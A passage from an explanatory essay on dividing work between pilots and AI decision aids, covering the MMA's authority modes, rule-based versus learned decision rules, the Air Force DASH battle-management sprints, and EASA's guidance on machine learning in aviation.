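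Yadrick, Judge and Riley knew that many pilots disliked dynamic allocation. They agreed that the real issue was whether the pilot could predict what the system would and would not do, so they limited the aid to five modes with clear boundaries. The right-hand column shows what each mode might mean if headquarters brings forward the time at a waypoint.

| Mode | What the aid may do | After a change of arrival time |
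|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Monitor and plan, but send no messages and take no action | Works out that the aircraft will be late, but does not tell the pilot |
| Standby | Also contact the pilot when a condition he has set occurs | Alerts him if he asked to hear about delays of over ten seconds |
| Advisor | Give assessments, plans and instructions | Recommends a new speed or a shorter route |
| Assistant | Also perform tasks the pilot has given it | Changes the speed, if he has given it that task |
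| Associate | Also take over tasks as the need arises | Takes over the speed if he is busy with a missile |

The pilot could select any mode at any time, and the cockpit would always display the current one. He would also have a "panic button" to make the aid fly the aircraft to safety while he reoriented himself.

This answers the objection well in the first four modes, because the pilot only has to remember one setting and the tasks he has handed over himself. But the problem returns in Associate mode, where the aid can take over tasks by itself, so the pilot can no longer tell from the mode which of the 1,024 divisions applies.

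Another proposed rule applied when a fault or missing information prevented the aid from working in the selected mode. The aid would tell the pilot why and drop to the highest mode it could manage. It would then have to return any tasks it could no longer perform. In Associate mode, the aid would have taken tasks because the pilot was busy, so he could get several back at once, probably at a bad moment. The three presented the modes as one promising approach and said that much work remained, including studies to set the thresholds for changing mode.

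With the helicopter's associate, by contrast, the pilots approved the possible divisions of each task before the flight. Miller and Hannen give the example of a report to headquarters about an enemy sighting. The pilots might allow three arrangements: the copilot sends it, the computer prepares it for the copilot's approval, or the computer sends it alone. The software could choose only among these. The PACT contracts of the later British Cognitive Cockpit project also set limits beforehand.

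Such limits rule out unwelcome surprises, but the pilot cannot tell from them which arrangement is in force. Ten tasks with three approved arrangements each would allow 59,049 combinations. The pilots could also mark an arrangement as strongly preferred, but the software weighed this against other benefits, such as a lower workload. A pilot who preferred his copilot to send the report might therefore find that the computer had already sent it.

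The helicopter's designers dealt with part of this problem by adding four small illuminated buttons to each pilot's panel. These showed the software's estimate of the current mission phase, the pilot's main task and the copilot's main task, along with its own main task. Pilots could press a button to correct anything they disagreed with. In the simulator, they rated the four buttons between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness, where 4 meant "of considerable use". They also found the software's control of the displays almost always predictable. But they never had to keep track of tasks that moved between them and the computer, so these ratings do not show whether four buttons would be enough for that.

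Another possible answer comes from research on human teams. Selcon and Taylor's review of social psychology found that a fixed, clear division works well for tasks that follow a definite plan, while a flexible one helps with uncertain problems that need a lot of communication. An aid could therefore keep fuel monitoring permanently and change only its share of the work on threats. However, aircrew in the MMA trial were least willing to give up control of the route, which depends heavily on the threats. The tasks best suited to a flexible division may therefore include those where aircrew like it least.

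### Later flights and the trials of 2025

The Army later tested the helicopter associate in flight, and Boeing (1999) announced that a modified Apache had completed more than 91 successful sorties in two months at Yuma, Arizona. These flights show that the associate could work outside a simulator. To find out whether reassigning tasks helps, researchers would have to compare flights in which the associate could reassign them with flights in which it could not.

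For combat pilots, *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* describes a testbed where researchers could make such a comparison with a modern AI system. The European trials of 2025 involved civil aircraft. In May, four test pilots made four flights near Gorizia, Italy, in a four-seat light aircraft carrying DARWIN, an AI-based digital co-pilot. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* reports that the pilots tried DARWIN in normal flight and in simulated emergencies. Four flights can reveal software faults and awkward displays, but they are too few to measure an effect on safety.

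In the autumn, the German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) ran a larger study, which put 21 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator with AIR-DA, a digital assistant intended to support pilots in all phases of flight. The researchers are interested in airliners that one pilot would fly for part or all of a journey. The division of work would have to change whenever a second pilot left the cockpit to rest.

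*Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, reports that the team tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their strategic decisions, workload and situational awareness, and asked how far they trusted the assistant. The eye tracking could fill a gap left by the earlier trials, which relied heavily on what pilots said afterwards. If a pilot stops looking at the fuel display once the assistant is watching it, the recording will show this even if he believes he kept checking.

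## Tasks whose decision rules cannot be fully written in advance

An aid can take over a task in flight only if it can make the decisions the task requires. The MMA's engineers wrote each decision as a rule, which worked well for checking speed and fuel before a waypoint. Re-routing was harder, because crews weighed factors, such as the weather, that the MMA left out.

### A rule for choosing a route

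The MMA's route planner followed a rule that weighed the danger from threats against the penalty for leaving the plan. A rule like this always produces an answer, but the answer depends on numbers that somebody has to choose.

Suppose a missile battery blocks the next leg and there are two ways round it. The valley route exposes the aircraft for 8 seconds and leaves 40 kg of combat fuel. The ridge route exposes it for 20 seconds and leaves 90 kg. The ridge therefore saves 50 kg of fuel but adds 12 seconds of exposure. If the designers treat each second of exposure as equivalent to 5 kg of fuel, the extra exposure counts as 60 kg, which is more than the ridge saves, so the computer picks the valley. At 3 kg per second, the extra exposure counts as only 36 kg and the computer picks the ridge.

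The aircraft can measure or calculate the fuel and the exposure, but deciding how much fuel to use to reduce exposure takes judgement. A pilot with a tanker waiting ahead would give up more fuel to avoid a second of exposure than a pilot without one. The designers could add a condition for the tanker, another for cloud in the valley and a third for friendly aircraft already using it. Yadrick, Judge and Riley wrote in the 1990 Wright Laboratory proceedings that a set of rules "may always need yet another conditional statement". The conditions also interact. Eight yes-or-no conditions make 256 combinations, and the designers will not have thought about most of them.

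The fuel check largely avoids this problem because physics limits what can affect the answer. Wind, weight, height and speed matter, but the enemy's intentions and the pilot's confidence flying in cloud do not change how much fuel the engines burn at a given speed.

### Structured and unstructured parts

Few decisions consist entirely of rules or entirely of judgement. In his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Semi-Structured Decision Processes*, Kaliardos (1999) called a process structured if people can reduce it to well-defined rules, so that someone could write it as a traditional computer algorithm using if-then statements or mathematical functions. He called a process unstructured if they cannot. A semi-structured decision contains both kinds of process, connected in a known way.

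Applied to the re-route, the distinction gives something like this:

| Part of the decision | Can designers write a rule? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate arrival time and fuel for each route | Yes | The formulas are known and the aircraft can measure the quantities |
| Calculate exposure to a known battery | Yes | The computer holds the terrain and the radar's range |
| Judge whether the battery is a decoy | Partly | The enemy is trying to mislead the sensors |
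| Judge whether this pilot can fly the valley in cloud | Partly | It depends on his skill and on weather the aircraft may not measure |
| Decide how much danger the target justifies | No | It is a moral choice that somebody must answer for |

Kaliardos grouped the reasons for leaving part of a task unstructured. Designers may not understand the task well enough, or its surroundings may be too ambiguous and uncertain. People may want a human to make a moral judgement or take responsibility. A rule may also cost too much to build, check and maintain. Better sensors and more research can weaken most of these reasons, but sensors cannot determine who should be responsible for risking a crew. If aircraft start to receive reliable cloud heights, for example, designers can turn part of the judgement about the valley into a rule.

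Structuring a process is different from automating it, because people can follow checklists and a computer can carry out an unstructured process if it has learned from examples. The designer is therefore choosing when a decision is made. The designer can settle it in advance by writing a rule, or leave that part unstructured so that the pilot decides during the flight, knowing things the designer could not. Leaving it to the pilot makes the system more flexible, but the designer loses control over how the pilot will decide.

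A designer who cannot fully write a task's decision rules can still control what the pilot sees, but the display may change the pilot's judgement in ways that nobody can predict from a description of the task. For example, a pilot may decide differently if the fuel gauge has digits instead of a needle, whereas a written rule gives the same result with either. Designers can therefore check on paper the parts of a task that follow written rules, but they need crews to test the rest.

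Kaliardos admitted that the classification is partly subjective, and he offered it as a way to analyse designs, not to produce them. The classification also does not establish whether the pilot's judgement is good. A pilot who avoids a valley but cannot explain why may be responding to something the computer cannot detect, or repeating a habit learned on an older aircraft.

### Old habits and new tasks

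Habits are a problem for any method that starts by asking crews how they work now. Citing a 1984 objection by Chinnis, Cohen and Resnick, Yadrick, Judge and Riley warned that dividing up existing tasks may preserve an inferior way of working. Analysing the present job may not be enough, because an electronic crew member can change the tasks.

A pilot may compare only two or three routes because he has no time for more. A task model based on his account would impose the same limit on the computer, though the computer could compare hundreds. The model would also omit the task of choosing which of those hundreds to show him, since no pilot has ever had to do it. And if he explains in a briefing room how he weighs fuel, cloud and threats, he may describe a comparison that he would skip during a missile attack.

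Copying the crews helped the MMA team in one way, since aircrew could compare the machine's reasoning with their own. A better method would keep the crews' expertise without copying their current routine.

Ernst, Militello and Roth developed a method of this kind, called integrated cognitive analysis, and applied it to an attack mission by the US Army's planned Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft, an advanced helicopter. The analysts first describe the world in which the aircraft will operate, the demands that world will make, and what the crew will have to think about. They use this to produce design concepts. They then study how the people and machines in each concept depend on one another, model and simulate the work, and compare the trade-offs. *A Strategy for Determining Optimal Crewing in Future Vertical Lift*, by Ernst, Roth and colleagues, presented an earlier version that began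 with the possible allocations. Starting with the future mission answers Chinnis and his colleagues better, because analysts can look for new tasks before they divide the old ones.

The tasks in a future job are hard to model because nobody has done the job yet. *Envisioning User Requirements for First-of-a-Kind Future Rotorcraft*, by Sushereba, Militello and colleagues, discusses this problem for the crewing of the Army's new helicopters. The analysis depends heavily on how well the analysts imagine the mission, and two teams could imagine it differently.

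*Future Vertical Lift Cognitive Workload Risk Mitigation Study* (Ernst, Militello and colleagues, 2020), a related study of workload, provides the most useful finding for allocating tasks. It lists the coordination work that automation would give the crew: following what the machine is doing, checking its mode and health, and anticipating what it will do next.

The study identified seven features of the new aircraft that would probably affect workload, including working with drones launched in flight, combining data from new kinds of sensor, a faster pace of operations, and supervising machines with different degrees of autonomy. Across these features, crews would need to judge how far to trust the automation, manage interruptions and cope with sudden peaks in workload. Interviews about flying an existing helicopter might miss much of this, because crews that don't launch drones have no routine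 for supervising them.

Ernst and colleagues concluded that the Army was on track to control the risk of overload. This forecast depended on planned research and changes in tactics producing the expected results. They urged the Army to fund that research fully and to keep testing an integrated cockpit in simulators and in flight.

The study's summary does not establish how many people the helicopter needed. The research organisation MITRE separately studied whether it could fly without a pilot. According to C4ISRNET's *Future Army recon helicopter will still need pilots, study finds* (2023), MITRE expected that by 2030 full autonomy would still fail at more than three-quarters of the tasks it studied. It found at least 10 high-risk and 18 medium-risk obstacles to removing the pilot. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the forecast may be too pessimistic. People could also provide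 the expected input remotely, so the result does not establish how many seats the aircraft needed.

The Army later cancelled the helicopter in favour of mostly uncrewed equipment, according to C4ISRNET, so nobody could check the workload forecast against an aircraft in service. If the aircraft had no crew aboard, somebody on the ground or in another aircraft would still have to do the supervision that Ernst and her colleagues described.

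### Rules learned from examples

If experts cannot state a rule, a computer may be able to learn one from what they do. Yadrick, Judge and Riley were exploring this in 1990 as an alternative to writing ever more conditions. They proposed describing each encounter with measurements such as the type of threat, its distance and the defences the aircraft had left. A statistical model would then use expert judgements or simulated flights to match patterns in these measurements to tactics. They wrote that the idea was promising but that nobody had adequately developed or tested it.

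Honeywell's Learning Systems for Pilot Aiding took a different approach. It analysed simulator flights to determine why a pilot's tactic had succeeded. Keith Levi and colleagues wrote in the same Wright Laboratory volume that the program could learn a tactic from a single flight. It kept the conditions that mattered and discarded the intermediate reasoning.

In their example, a pilot escapes a missile site's radar by turning at right angles to it. This type of radar picks out aircraft by how fast they approach or recede, so it has difficulty distinguishing an aircraft flying across the beam from the ground. The program learned that an aircraft is safe from a site tracking it if the aircraft's heading is within 7.5 degrees of that right angle. At 480 knots, this keeps the aircraft's speed towards or away from the radar below about 63 knots.

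The program then sorted the conditions by whether the pilot could easily control them. He cannot easily control whether the site is tracking him, so that became a test for choosing the tactic. His heading, which he can control, became something for the aid to monitor and correct. In the MMA's terms, the program had found much of the stimulus as well as the decision rule.

Learning also revealed that an engineer who had written the same tactic by hand had left out the label identifying the missile site, causing a simulator fault that went unnoticed for a long time. In the later Wright Laboratory proceedings, Miller and Riley concluded that pilots and squadrons differ too much for one general aid to suit them all, so squadrons would need an easy way to modify its knowledge. The learning program made that more practical by cutting the work on each new plan from about a week to about an hour.

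The learned tactic was still an explicit rule, so an engineer could read the figure of 7.5 degrees and dispute it, or trace it back to the engineers' account of how radar behaves. But if that account was wrong, the program could repeat the error in every tactic that relied on it.

Neural networks adjust a large set of internal numbers until their outputs match the training examples. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and it is hard to read. Kaliardos used neural networks as his main example of automating an unstructured process. They may capture judgements that pilots cannot explain, but he warned that they reproduce exact rules imprecisely. A network trained on addition might output 4.03 for 2 plus 2. It therefore makes sense to use a network to suggest routes through difficult terrain and ordinary arithmetic to calculate fuel.

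### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has recently tested software on decisions that are much less clear-cut than a fuel check. It started from a 2022 model that resembles the MMA's task models. DefenseScoop reports that the model splits command and control into 52 subfunctions, each consisting of a specific choice and the information needed to make it. For the experiments, the Air Force told companies its requirements and the outputs it expected. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that everything in between was up to industry. The companies therefore received a task model without the decision rule.

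The Air Force calls these experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The participants were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces from a control centre instead of flying. Developers watched them work and built tools for them in about two weeks.

Five software teams took part in the first sprint, in April 2025. US and Canadian battle managers worked through a scenario without the new tools, then through similar ones with them (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Seven teams took part in the second sprint that summer (U.S. Department of War, 2025, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*). Seven also took part in the third, in September, when British operators joined the Americans and Canadians. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*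 (Henley, 2026) reports the results of the third sprint.

| Sprint | Decision | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Which actions against a target or other object are possible, allowed and desirable | Decisions seven times faster with the tools; three times as many valid solutions; machine errors on a par with human ones |
| DASH 2 | Which available weapon suits a target | Recommendations in under 10 seconds; 30 times as many options; accuracy on a par with people |
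| DASH 3 | Which sequence of actions will achieve the commander's aim | Machines under 1 minute, with 97 per cent of options valid for the best; people about 19 minutes, with 48 per cent valid |

These large differences show that software can handle decisions well beyond the MMA's arithmetic. However, DASH 3 compared the best system with typical human performance, which favors the machines. In the first sprint, crews also practiced with the scenarios before they received the tools, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

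If only 48 per cent of the crews' plans were valid, a program trained to copy them would learn from more invalid plans than valid ones. Chinnis and his colleagues raised a similar objection. The problem suggests that developers should train software on the outcomes of plans, or on plans that experts have checked.

When software generates options quickly, some of the work shifts to checking them. Two companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A commander who spent 10 seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read the options for one problem. In one case, according to the U.S. Department of War, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. Among 300 options, that would cut the number of invalid ones from 90 to fewer than 30, but a person or a machine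 would still have to find them.

Weather was again a problem in DASH 3, more than thirty years after the MMA crews had complained about it. The simulation could not fully include it, so people introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. Ohlund said that weather was not a primary focus, but the commander of the host unit told SIGNAL Media that including it was important. The 97 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how the best system would cope with live weather data. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant AI outputs), but he remained cautious about language models that had not learned military terms.

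In September 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reported a later sprint in which a mixed Air Force and Space Force crew worked with several companies' tools. Software measured each trial as it ran, so developers and crews could see the effects at once. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These will be harder to score. Assessors can mark a plan invalid if the aircraft runs out of fuel, but two competent commanders may disagree about whether a target was worth the risk.

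### What replaces reading the rule

If a neural network proposes re-routes for a combat pilot, engineers have to test its decision rule because they cannot read it, but they still have to specify the rest of the task model. The goal is to reach the target and return with acceptable risk. The stimulus might be a new missile battery within 20 miles of the route. The information includes the threats, terrain, fuel and weather, and the output might be three routes with the arrival time, fuel and exposure for each. The model also includes the authority level and the deadline for the pilot's reply.

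For a written rule, designers need to list only the quantities it uses, but for a network they also need to list the range of conditions its training examples covered. If the network learned from flights with cloud above 1,000 feet, they should not assume that it can choose a valley when the cloud is at 400 feet. A simple written check can detect that the cloud is below the range and return the choice to the pilot. However, it can check only conditions that somebody thought to record, which will not include an enemy's new tactic.

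Engineers have to test a network to learn much of what they could learn about a written rule by reading it. Anyone can see from the waypoint rule what will happen at 499 or 501 knots. To be 95 per cent confident that a network fails in fewer than 1 in 100 encounters, a team would need about 300 independent and representative encounters without a failure. For 1 in 1,000, it would need about 3,000. Most of these would have to be simulations, so the result would also depend on how well the simulator represented the enemy. Each time developers retrained the network, they would have to repeat at least some of the tests.

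Written rules can also limit the damage from a bad proposal. The MMA could run its speed and fuel checks on every route the network produced and reject any that the aircraft could not fly. This is a semi-structured decision in Kaliardos's sense, because written rules set limits on what the learned part suggests. The checks would protect the pilot from running out of fuel, but not from a flyable route over a battery missing from the map.

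European regulators are developing a similar combination of evidence for civil aviation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued guidance on two levels of machine learning. Level 1 covers systems that assist a person. Level 2 covers human-AI teaming, including systems that take decisions automatically under human oversight. An MMA that only proposed routes would be Level 1, while one that released chaff and then told the pilot would be closer to Level 2.

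The guidance develops the idea of learning assurance, which means evidence that the training data and process have produced a system that will perform as required in its intended conditions. It also covers explainability, which means giving people understandable reasons for an output. Learning assurance happens mostly before the flight and helps an engineer decide whether to allow the system on board. An explanation can help the pilot decide whether to accept a particular route, but only if he can absorb it in the time available. For example, "Avoids the battery at the bridge, assumes clear weather" would be more useful to him than a list of the network's internal numbers.

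EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025) reports that the specifications cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. A further draft of EASA's guidance adds Level 3, where the person may be in another place or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which includes explicit rules like the MMA's.
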